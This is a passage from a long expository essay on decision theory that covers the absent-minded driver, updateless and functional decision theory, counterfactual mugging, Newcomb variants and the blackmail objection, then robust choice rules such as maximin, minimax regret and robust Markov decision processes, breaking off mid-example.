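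If the driver keeps revising in this way and adjusts his beliefs to match, he will be content only with a policy of exiting with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19.

Piccione and Rubinstein called the conflict a paradox because the driver learns nothing on the road that he didn't expect and his preferences stay the same. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ, but without paradox or inconsistency. On their view, a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there, but he knows that he reasons the same way at the other junction. They regard the test with the one-off change as the only correct one, and the plan to exit with probability 1/3 passes it.

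Several other economists reached the same policy in the same journal issue using different methods. Itzhak Gilboa, for example, treated the driver as two agents, each equally likely to move first. The drawback is that this two-agent game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2, which no single absent-minded driver can achieve.

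In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their response to these papers, Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver should treat a change of action as a one-off when he knows he may soon face the same circumstances. They also describe a case where he does control his later behaviour. At each junction, a program calculates his policy and then lets him either act on the result or erase the program and install a fixed probability of continuing from there on. If he believes he would have declined this offer at any earlier junction, installing a probability of 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if he always accepts the offer, he accepts it at the first junction, and his average payoff is 1.

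This case is a good reply to the claim that nobody could control a later junction, but it doesn't make exiting more often a better policy. The expected payoff, 4p − 3p², never exceeds 4/3, whatever the driver works out at a junction. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the ex ante optimum "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They say they have no firm view on how an agent who reconsiders at every junction ought to reason, which is still in dispute.

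### Counting visits or counting trips

The driver also seems to value the trip more at a junction than at the bar, even though he was certain to reach a junction. He would sell the trip for 4/3 at the bar, but at a junction he values it at 1.6. This happens because trips worth 0 contain one junction and trips worth 4 or 1 contain two, so averaging over junctions gives the better trips double weight.

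*The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion note by Aumann and his co-authors, shows that such a jump can be sensible. The passenger's journey starts at X and ends at A half the time. Otherwise it goes on to Y, and from there to B or C with equal probability. At both X and Y, he can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if he ends up at C. A ticket is worth $25 at X and $50 at Y, so he would want one only at Y, but he can't tell the two apart. If he buys at every chance, he makes an average profit of $5 per journey. If he weights X and Y by how often he visits them, his probability of being at X is 2/3, so he values a ticket at about $33 and is right to buy it.

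Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule in which each complete trip keeps its original probability, and the agent divides this equally among the junctions on the trip. For the driver with p = 2/3, the probability of being at the first junction is 2/3 under this rule instead of 0.6. Continuing at just the current junction is then worth about 1.67 and exiting about 1.33, so the best policy fails the one-off test.

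This way of forming beliefs can also lose money. A coin decides whether the agent will pass one checkpoint or two that look the same. At each checkpoint, somebody offers a bet that pays $1.10 if there is one checkpoint and costs $1 if there are two. An agent who counts trips thinks the two cases are equally likely and accepts every time. He wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, so he loses 45 cents per trip on average.

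He takes the loss because he treats each acceptance as a separate act. If he reasons evidentially, accepting now is evidence that he accepts at any other checkpoint too, so he expects an average of 1/2 × $1.10 − 1/2 × $2 = −$0.45 and turns the bet down. A belief rule is therefore hard to judge without the decision rule paired with it. Counting visits suits an agent who considers changing one act, while an agent whose identical choices all change together is better suited to counting trips.

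### Taylor's generalisation

The driver's result holds for a large class of problems. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* covers agents that have no memory and respond only to their current observation. "Cartesian" means that the agent is described as separate from its environment, receiving observations and producing actions. UDT is updateless decision theory, which here means following the policy with the highest ex ante value. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is the rule of counting visits.

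Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if, after each observation, it uses only actions with the highest expected utility. The agent calculates expected utility causally, weighting each possible state in proportion to how often the policy leads there. Taylor proves that every policy with the highest ex ante value is locally optimal.

The proof uses a small change in what the policy does after one observation. The change's effect on the ex ante value is the sum of its effects at each visit, weighted by how often that visit happens. For the driver, continuing instead of exiting at the first junction gains 4 − 3p, and he always gets there. Continuing at the second junction loses 3, and he gets there with probability p. The total is 4 − 3p − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is the slope of 4p − 3p². If some action were better than one the policy uses, a small shift towards it would raise the ex ante value,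 so the policy wouldn't be the best.

Newcomb's problem fits the theorem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent and the agent can't tell whether it is the copy. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent cares about the real payout even when it is the copy. The agent runs once as the copy and once in reality, so it gives each a 50% probability. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy, because the predictor then fills the box, and loses $1,000 if the agent is real. A causal agent with these beliefs therefore takes one box. Counterfactual mugging also fits the theorem under similar assumptions.

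This reconciliation is clever, but it works only if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. If the predictor relies on a personality test or on the agent's past choices, the agent has no reason to think it may be inside a prediction, and causal reasoning again leads it to take both boxes. Taylor also doesn't know how to extend the analysis to environments that are not Cartesian, such as one in which the agent simulates its predictor.

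Her theorem also works in only one direction. The man who always uses the damp left drawer has a locally optimal policy, even though a better one is available. Taylor compares this to two players with a shared goal who settle on an inferior equilibrium because neither can improve the outcome alone. The test also assumes that the agent already follows the policy being tested. Passing it is a form of ratifiability, which matters again when an agent has to learn its policy.

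A comment below the post gives a matching result for evidential agents. The best policy again passes if the agent counts trips and assumes it acts the same way whenever it makes the same observation. The agent divides each trip among its visits but changes all those visits together, and these two effects cancel out. The result can fail if choices made after different observations are also linked, a limit the comment credits to Vincent Conitzer.

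### Two ways in which decision theories differ

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents an agent's decision separately from the rule that produces it. A causal graph draws variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows. A mechanised graph adds a point for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind an agent's decision is its decision rule, which for a problem with one decision is its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule influences both the prediction and the decision, so the graph needs no arrow from the decision back to the earlier prediction.

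Decision theories differ partly in how the agent connects a choice with its outcomes. Under an evidential theory, the agent conditions on the choice, treating it as evidence about the outcomes. Under a causal theory, it intervenes on the choice, setting that variable from outside and ignoring whatever normally determines it. Under a functional theory, it also intervenes, but in a graph with logical links, where changing a program's result changes it everywhere the program runs.

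Decision theories also differ in what the agent chooses and when it evaluates the choice. An "updateful" theory picks an action given what the agent has observed, while an updateless one picks a decision rule without using the observation. If U is utility, D the action, R the decision rule and O the observation, ordinary CDT maximises E[U | do(D), O], where "do" marks an intervention, and updateless CDT maximises E[U | do(R)]. FDT also maximises E[U | do(R)], but in the graph with logical links.

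The two questions give six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, even though it reasons causally, because setting its decision rule changes both the prediction and its choice. It defects against a twin because altering one player's compiled program has no physical effect on the other player's copy, so choosing a policy is not enough to make cooperation the better option. FDT cooperates because it treats the twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own. The evidential agents make the same choices as each other in both problems, but differ in transparent Newcomb, where the agent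 sees whether the box is full before it chooses.

The theories also require different kinds of data. An evidential agent can use observations of what happened to similar agents who made each choice. A CDT agent needs an experiment that assigns actions at random, from far enough outside the problem that no predictor could foresee the assignments. An updateless CDT agent needs an experiment that compares policies by assigning decision rules at random.

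MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would work for FDT, even in principle, because nobody has a formal theory of logical causation. They think updateless EDT could probably substitute for it, since updateless EDT needs only observational data and seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion.

The classification makes the disagreement easier to locate, although it simplifies FDT a little. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent chooses an output for the current observation, which MacDermott and colleagues treat as choosing the whole rule. The classification also can't determine which arrows to draw, because the causal and functional rows already differ on whether a twin's policy depends on one's own.

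### Evidence from one action or from a whole policy

An evidential agent that acts repeatedly can treat only its next action as evidence about the world, or it can also treat everything it would go on to do as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define a theory for each option. Both add up the expected utility of what the agent will see at each step. The action-evidential version predicts the next observation from the history and the next action. The policy-evidential version also conditions on the policy the agent would follow from then until the end of its lifetime.

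A variant of the smoking lesion shows the difference. In this variant, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later come across a kitten that it would enjoy stroking. Both evidential agents would refuse to stroke the kitten, just as an evidential agent refuses to smoke.

The policy-evidential agent plans from the start not to stroke the kitten. It concludes from this plan that it probably doesn't have the parasite, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent has not yet met a kitten, so it draws no such conclusion and makes the appointment. A causal agent sees the doctor and strokes the kitten, which Everitt and colleagues count as the winning behaviour here.

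In this case the policy-evidential agent turns down a useful treatment because of something it would do in a situation that may never arise. Considering whole policies is therefore no improvement if the agent treats its policy merely as a symptom. The parasite, like the smoking lesion, isn't affected by what the agent would do.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that the distinction disappears for causal agents, because once an agent intervenes on its next action, intervening on its later actions too tells it nothing more about the next observation. This is consistent with the table above, where CDT and updateless CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, because the two papers intervene on different things. Everitt and colleagues set a series of actions, which cannot alter a prediction already made, while MacDermott and colleagues set the decision rule that the predictor responded to.

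The causal agent's choice also depends on how the modeller describes chance. The modeller can give Newcomb's problem a hidden state, the contents of the box, that exists before the agent acts. Or the modeller can leave out the hidden state and use the earlier description of a machine that pays out at random, with odds that depend on the action. Everitt and colleagues show that replacing hidden states with chance in this way never changes what an evidential agent does, because the probability of each observation after each action stays the same. But the causal agent switches to one box, because it then treats the payout as an effect of its action. Everitt and colleagues leave open the general question of which uncertainties belong in the hidden state.

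## Whether to follow the best policy after learning more

In Newcomb's problem, the agent has to choose without seeing what is in the opaque box. The conflict between policies and single actions is stronger when the agent can see, because the policy that was best before it looked can prescribe an action that it now knows will leave it worse off.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard example in 2009 on the internet forum LessWrong. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that it would hand over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she is asking for the money.

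If she never errs, the two policies are worth:

- pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- refuse on tails: $0

Even a poor predictor will do. Paying is the better policy as soon as her accuracy exceeds 50.5%.

But the coin has already landed tails, so an agent that pays now loses $100 and gets nothing back. Causal and evidential decision theorists both keep the money, because paying would neither cause them to receive the $10,000 nor be evidence that they will.

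### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees $1,000 in the small box and also sees whether the large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. A policy now needs one action for a full large box and another for an empty one, so there are four deterministic policies. Whoever tells the story must also specify which of the two responses the predictor looks at. She might fill the large box if she expects the agent to leave the small one on seeing the large one full, or if she expects it to do so on seeing the large one empty. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

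| On seeing it full, take | On seeing it empty, take | She looks at the "full" response | She looks at the "empty" response |
|---|---|---|---|
| large box only | large box only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| large box only | both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| both | large box only | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| both | both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Causal and evidential agents take both boxes whatever they see, so they follow the policy in the bottom row. Under the best policy in the last column, an agent that sees an empty large box leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. With a perfect predictor this never happens, because an agent with this policy always finds the large box full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, it happens in about one game in a hundred, and the policy still averages $990,990, compared with $11,000 for always taking both boxes.

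Abram Demski, who defends updateless choice, thinks such stories often start too late. In a reply to MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he says that any decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it. By this standard, a story that opens with the agent looking at an empty box omits the process that determines how often such an agent sees one.

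### The flood plain

This can happen without a mind reader. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. Its best rule is never to build levees there, since people who believe the rule will live elsewhere. But once houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them wash away. People foresee this, so they build on the plain and the government builds the levees.

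Suppose living on the plain is worth 20 to the residents, levees cost 60, and a flood without levees does 100 in damage. If everyone believes the rule, nobody builds and the total is 0. Once the houses are there, the total is 20 − 60 = −40 with levees and 20 − 100 = −80 without them, so a government that always does what is best from now on builds the levees and ends up at −40.

Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that was best at the start stops being best later, although the government's aims haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened. Kydland and Prescott argued for fixed rules over case-by-case discretion. In this example, a law against building on the plain would be enough.

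A real government also has other flood plains, so letting one village flood might do good by discouraging people from building on the others. Philosophers usually stipulate that the agent will never face a similar problem again, which rules out such reasons.

### Four ways to respond

An updateless agent pays the mugger, treating the $100 as its loss on a good bet. A similar bet is a coin toss that wins the agent $2 or costs it $1, where nothing forces the loser to pay. If the other party is a good predictor who pays only people who would have paid her, an agent that refuses to pay when it loses will never collect the $2.

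An updateless agent still uses evidence. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasted both kinds and found that he prefers hummus. He argues that maximising by the original probabilities would mean choosing avocado. Demski answers that the best policy, even by those probabilities, is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. The walker who follows the forecast likewise acts on evidence. An updateless agent departs from ordinary updating only when something in the environment responds to what it would do in other situations.

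The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because it adopted that plan, even when another action has come to look better. In his view, rational agents ought to benefit from being able to keep to a plan. The causal agent pays $300,000 for a contract that will force it to one-box, while a resolute agent can keep to a plan to one-box without paying for a contract. Critics ask why a decision made yesterday should count against a sure gain today. Resolute choice also gives no guidance to an agent that never made a plan, such as one that first hears of the coin after it has landed.

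An agent can bind itself in advance and still choose act by act wherever it isn't bound. Schwarz accepts this for Newcomb's problem in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). He takes the term "binding" from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who concluded in 2004 that ideally rational agents need this capacity. On Schwarz's account, the earlier binding makes the agent take one box automatically, without deciding to, so he can still hold that nobody rationally decides to one-box.

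The fourth position is plain act-by-act choice, with no binding. In counterfactual mugging, the four compare as follows:

| | Hears of the game before the toss | First hears of it after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless | pays; worth $4,950 ex ante | pays |
| Resolute | plans to pay, and pays; $4,950 | refuses, having made no plan |
| Binding in advance | binds itself and pays; $4,950 less the cost of binding | refuses |
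| Act by act | refuses; $0 | refuses |

Drawing up a whole plan in advance can differ from choosing a policy. Schwarz describes an agent choosing between two doors. Behind the left door is a box with $7. Behind the right door are a black box and a white box, and the agent may take only one of them. A psychologist has worked out which of the two the agent would take if it chose the right door, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other.

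Suppose the agent is sure it will go left and has no idea which box it would have taken had it gone right. If it evaluates policies causally, it holds the boxes' contents fixed and expects an average of $5 from both "right, then black" and "right, then white", so going left for $7 looks best. But going right and then taking whichever box it naturally would take would earn $10. A table of policies avoids this mistake because the psychologist's prediction varies with the row.

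### Why aren't the two-boxers rich?

One-boxers argue for their method by saying that it makes people rich. The philosopher Preston Greene calls decision theories designed to meet this test "success-first". On his account, a decision theorist invents rules as an engineer would, then tests them as a scientist would, by finding out which ones bring about what is valuable.

David Lewis and James Joyce replied that the two-boxer never had a chance to be rich. Her large box was empty, so she could get $0 or $1,000, and she took the $1,000. The one-boxer could get $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum. Joyce's two-boxer may well wish she had been the sort of person who takes one box, but she still thinks she made the best choice from the options she had.

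They are right about the offers. But the government on the flood plain could use the same defence, since it chose −40 over −80. It faced those options because everyone knew how it would choose. Whether the defence succeeds depends on whether an agent is answerable for its policy, and the two sides disagree about that.

Comparing how well each theory's followers do won't settle which theory is right. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critique of FDT, points out that in the smoking lesion problem, followers of EDT don't smoke and tend to be healthier, because people who don't smoke are less likely to have the lesion. EDT therefore does better by this measure in a case that FDT's defenders use as an objection to EDT.

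A fairer test would assign decision rules at random, as in the experiment that MacDermott and colleagues describe for updateless CDT. The people told to smoke would have no more lesions than anyone else and would be better off for smoking. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would respond to the assigned rules, so the one-boxers would still get rich. Random assignment gives "success" a clear meaning, but a two-boxer can accept every result and say the experiment shows which rule it is lucky to be given.

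*Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that "a better decision theory" might mean. Two-boxing would do better if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice, but among actual agents, one-boxers do better. Another comparison is which kind of agent a programmer would do best to write. The essay concludes that there is probably no further fact about which theory is correct. The list is useful even without that conclusion, because a person who cites success as evidence for a theory should say which of these comparisons they made.

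Which disposition earns more also depends on the environments. Schwarz invents "Newcomb's Revenge", where a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. With perfect predictors, the one-boxing disposition earns more on average only if the original problem makes up more than about 50.03% of encounters with the two problems.

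Yudkowsky and Soares would call the Revenge unfair, but Schwarz sees no important difference between the two demons. A commenter objects that people reward trustworthiness every day, while demons who punish it are rare. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity and their reputation, so a causal agent with ordinary human motives may already behave well in everyday cases. The commenter's point is a good reason to give the Revenge a low weight, but it is a claim about the world, not about rationality.

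### The bomb

MacAskill thinks any decision theory should satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent that is certain what each action would bring should take the action that brings the most. He argues against FDT with a case in which an agent must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected the agent to take the right box. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right box. The agent is alone in the universe, so it has no reputation to protect.

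FDT recommends the left box. Always taking the right box costs $100, while always taking the left box costs nothing except in the one case in a trillion trillion where it kills the agent. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy in advance, unless the agent considers burning to death worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill finds this recommendation far less plausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

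Demski replies that taking the left box is optimal according to the same probabilities that define the problem. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) stresses that the agent and the predictor compute the same function. This explains why the left box looked good beforehand, but how it helps an agent looking at the one case where the prediction was wrong is less clear.

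MacAskill's story also leaves it unclear what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when there is a bomb. The predictor then almost always leaves the left box empty, and the agent never burns. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) gives a later version in which the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, so the conflict remains. The two sides disagree about whether the tiny prior probability of being in this situation still matters to an agent that is in it, and neither has an argument that the other must accept.

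### What the prediction is based on

MacAskill also objects that predictors rarely run the agent's algorithm. For example, a predictor might only check whether the agent is Scottish or English, because Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. FDT then seems to recommend two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor made the forecast. He adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever a familiar one omits it is either computing something different or using a different notation, depending on how one reads the display.

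Two-boxing is the best policy in the Scottish case. Giving a Scot a new policy doesn't change where he was born, so the prediction is the same in every row of a table of policies. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this result, but MacAskill thinks they would then lose much of their original motivation.

The calculator case is harder. Demski points out that updateless choice makes perfect sense for a single player in a fully specified game, with no need to ask what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output. But whoever specifies the game has already decided which predictions change when the policy changes.

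### Blackmail and fatherhood

Schwarz is also the referee who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, where his main example is blackmail. A man can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep a ruinous secret from getting out. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay and approaches only those people. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the man is already being blackmailed, but he admits that he can't prove it's insane from neutral premises.

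The worse exposure is compared with paying, the more absurd it looks to refuse a blackmailer, and the more accurate the blackmailer must be for refusal to be the best policy. Suppose the blackmailer predicts whether each target would pay, is right with probability a, and threatens only those he expects to pay. A payer then faces the demand with probability a and a refuser with probability 1 − a. If paying costs 1 and exposure costs 9, refusing is the better policy only when a exceeds 90%. If paying costs $1 and exposure is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the blackmailer must err less than about once in a million cases.

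Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. A proud man who prefers ruin to giving in will refuse blackmail on causal grounds, and blackmailers will leave him alone. This works, but it gives the agent a new goal, and Schwarz concedes that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

In Schwarz's other example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. One commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this and counts having children as the winning choice. Other defenders change the case so that the father follows the same theory as his son, which means most followers of CDT are never born. In Schwarz's version, the father follows FDT whatever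 the son does, so a son who follows CDT is happier than one who follows FDT.

### An opponent who knows how the agent will respond

Another objection comes from a bargaining game. Two players each name a whole number below ten. If the numbers add up to less than ten, each player receives the number they named. Otherwise both get nothing. One player predicts the other perfectly and always gives the best response. The opponent knows this and names 8, so the predictor names 1.

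The program-search essay replies that the predictor loses because the opponent knows its policy, not because of its foresight, and that it should have considered a wider range of policies, including random ones. Suppose the predictor answers 5 with 4, but answers 8 with 1 only 60% of the time and otherwise names a number that ruins the deal. Naming 8 then earns the opponent 4.8 on average, less than the 5 it can safely get by naming 5. If the predictor treats other high demands the same way, the opponent names 5 and the predictor gets 4 instead of 1.

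This reply is sound but incomplete, because the new policy again requires the agent to give up money after the fact. It also does worse against opponents who always name 8, earning an average of 0.6 from them instead of 1. The new policy is an improvement if more than about 12% of opponents adjust their demands to the agent's policy.

### Right acts and good procedures

MacAskill thinks much of this dispute mixes up a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for what makes an act right, with a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks about nothing else will lose to one who follows sensible rules of thumb. CDT and EDT are proposed as criteria of rightness for acts. When Yudkowsky and Soares praise FDT because agents who use it do well, they seem to be recommending a decision procedure, and the best procedure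 depends on what the world is like.

He suggests judging everything, including acts, characters and rules, by its causal effects. Defecting can then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because others can recognize cooperators and treat them better.

FDT's defenders answer that their theory also evaluates something definite, the output of a decision procedure for a given input, and has the advantage that an agent following it would choose to keep following it. A causal agent that could rewrite itself today would start one-boxing for every prediction made from now on, but would still two-box whenever the predictor had examined it yesterday, because the rewrite cannot change the past. FDT's defenders find this cut-off date arbitrary. A causal decision theorist can reply that the date marks what the rewrite could affect,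 and that a theory may be true even if it implies that people should not think about it.

Both sides would therefore build the same agent in many cases, if they could build it before the prediction. They disagree about cases where the prediction has already been made and about agents that nobody has bound to a policy.

### Choosing a position, and paying for it

Someone who has found the best policy in a table has to ask whether the agent will keep to it. If they can fix the agent's behaviour before anything in the environment responds, they can install that policy. Fixing the behaviour may cost money, and the agent will then keep to the policy even if the table was wrong.

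If nothing will hold the agent to its policy, the people choosing the policy should rule out every one that the agent would abandon. On the flood plain, a government that chooses act by act has to rule out "never build levees", and the best remaining policy may be a ban on building. The loss is the difference in reward between the best policy and the best one the agent would follow, which is $4,950 in counterfactual mugging.

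A resolute agent avoids this loss without anything locking in its choice, if it made its plan in time. An updateless agent doesn't need an earlier plan, but it does need a prior, a set of probabilities from before it learned what it now knows, whereas CDT and EDT can work from the agent's present beliefs alone. Someone has to decide how far back the prior goes. If the mugger uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent has to reason as though it had not yet calculated that digit.

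The prior must also cover the possibility that the story is false. Suppose some people who tell it are genuine predictors, and the rest are frauds who always ask for $100 and never pay anyone. Then paying is the better policy only if more than about 2% of encounters are with genuine predictors.

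## Combining scores from many environments into one choice

An agent that meets the mugger may have no idea how many of the people who tell that story are genuine. It then has scores for each policy in several environments, but no policy is best in all of them, and there is no obvious way to weight the environments.

Suppose there are three policies and three environments, and somebody's best guess at the weights is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10:

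| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Weighted average | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 3 | 7.05 | 3 |

One policy dominates another if it earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. In the walker's table, following the forecast dominates doing the opposite. No policy dominates another in the present example, so the choice depends on the rule for combining scores.

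Maximum expected value picks A, the policy with the highest weighted average. Maximin picks B, the policy with the highest worst value.

Maximin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) considers someone who must act knowing only that the probability distribution that produced the data belongs to a given class. For example, an inspector has to accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a sample, without knowing what proportion of the batch is defective. Wald showed that one can treat such a problem as a zero-sum game in which an opponent picks the distribution and gains whatever the inspector loses. He counted losses instead of rewards, so his rule minimises the maximum loss and is called "minimax".

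Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) is the usual source for minimax regret, which compares each value with the best one attainable in the same environment. The best values here are 10, 10 and 5, so the regrets are:

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Minimax regret picks C, so the three rules pick three different policies. They disagree less in the walker's table, where minimax regret and an equally weighted average both favour following the forecast, while maximin favours always taking the umbrella.

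### Averaging

As already noted, coherent betting requires averaging, and averaging never picks a dominated policy if every weight is positive. The weights also don't need to be exact. In the example, if the first two environments stay equally likely, A has the highest average until the weight on the third exceeds 4/9, or about 44%.

C is the best policy only if the third environment gets a weight of at least 40%, and B only if it gets at least 44%. Someone who rejects A is therefore acting as though the third environment were quite likely. More generally, if a table is finite and no policy or random mixture of policies dominates a given policy, some set of weights makes that policy the best. Savage argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) that careful study of undominated choices leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities. By then he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded"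 devices of statistics, although he had helped to popularise them.

Averaging fails when the weights are badly wrong. Weighting environments by the length of their descriptions doesn't prevent this, because the choice of machine can put half the weight on a threat that the agent never tests. An average can also hide a disaster. Policy A earns 0 in the third environment, which may be too high a score if it means ruin. That is a fault in the scoring, and a lower score would correct it. If ruin is worth −100, A's average falls to −1.

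### Looking at the worst case

Maximin guarantees a minimum reward without weighting the environments. B earns at least 5 whichever environment is real, which is valuable if an opponent chooses the environment or if nobody has grounds for a guess.

The guarantee depends on which environments are in the class. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection to maximin, that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. If we add a fourth environment to the table in which every policy does badly, with A earning −20, C −21 and B −22, maximin now picks A because it does one or two units better there, and the other three environments don't affect the choice. Minimax regret still picks C, because the largest regret in the new environment is only 2.

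In the class of all computable environments, maximin ranks all policies equally, because some environment gives 0 reward whatever the agent does, and so every policy has the same worst value. Even in a small table, maximin can tie a policy with one that it dominates. For example, B would tie with a policy earning 5, 5 and 5. One should therefore discard dominated policies before applying maximin.

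In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor studied which axioms each of these rules satisfies. Puppe and Schlag show that maximin is still the only rule that satisfies Milnor's axioms when different states allow different payoffs, provided that the ranges of payoffs overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, a rule that ignores those states can also satisfy the axioms. The fourth environment above is such a state.

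The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives weight α to a policy's best value and 1 − α to its worst. In the original table, this rule picks B if α is below 0.5, C if it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and A if it is higher. But the rule still ignores all the values between the best and worst, and someone has to choose α.

### Regret and randomising

Regret excludes losses that no policy could have avoided, so it is attractive to people who will have to answer for a decision once the facts are known. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend it for elected politicians for this reason, and mention that policy analysts at RAND used it a lot.

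If randomising is allowed, C is no longer the best choice for minimising regret. Following A with probability q and B otherwise gives an expected regret of 4(1 − q) in the first two environments and 5q in the third. Both equal 20/9, or about 2.2, when q = 4/9, compared with 3 for C. Adding some C to the mixture doesn't help.

Randomising does not raise the maximin value in this table, because any mixture with A or C lowers the value in the third environment below 5. It does raise it in the earlier left-or-right example, where the first move is irreversible. A fair coin toss there guarantees an expected average reward of 0.5, so it is the best choice under both maximin and minimax regret.

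A randomised policy has low regret only in expectation. A politician who tosses the coin and gets A in the third environment still has a regret of 5, and must also justify having chosen a policy by coin toss.

### When an unchosen option changes the choice

Now add a policy D to the original table, earning 0, 0 and 12. The best value in the third environment rises from 5 to 12, which changes everyone's regret there:

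| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret now picks B instead of C, although B and C haven't changed and D isn't chosen. The weighted average still picks A and maximin still picks B. If randomising is allowed, the best mixture is now B with probability 10/13 and D with probability 3/13, instead of a mixture of A and B.

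This menu dependence makes ranking policies awkward. If B and C are the only options, they tie, because each has a largest regret of 2. Adding A puts C ahead, and then adding D puts B ahead. One of the objections Savage listed to the minimax rule is that it doesn't generate a simple ordering of acts.

A partial remedy is to measure regret against every policy the agent could follow, instead of a short list of candidates. Then nobody can change the choice by thinking of another candidate. But if the agent gains a new ability, its preference between two old policies can still reverse. Methods that use regret to select training environments also depend on which policies are available.

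### Robust Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the usual methods for finding the best policy need the probability of every transition. People estimate these from data, and the resulting policy may do badly if the estimates are wrong. A robust Markov decision process therefore replaces the single estimate with a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set. The task is to find

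max over π of min over P of V(π, P),

where P ranges over the uncertainty set. This is maximin, with each member of the set as one environment. The idea dates back to the 1970s, and Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the standard theory in 2005.

An uncertainty set commonly contains every transition model within some distance of the estimate. An exercise in Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), shows why the set should be built from data. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true transition probabilities, the chosen policy has at least a 95% chance of earning its calculated worst-case value or more in the real environment.

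Finding this policy is much easier if, within the set, the transitions out of each state can vary independently of those out of every other state. Specialists call such a set s-rectangular. A simplified example from Grand-Clément shows what goes wrong when a set is not s-rectangular.

An agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room, it collects a reward that averages 1 − p, where p is an unknown number between 0 and 1. In the second room, it can decline a bet and get 0, or accept it and win 1 with probability p and lose 1 otherwise.

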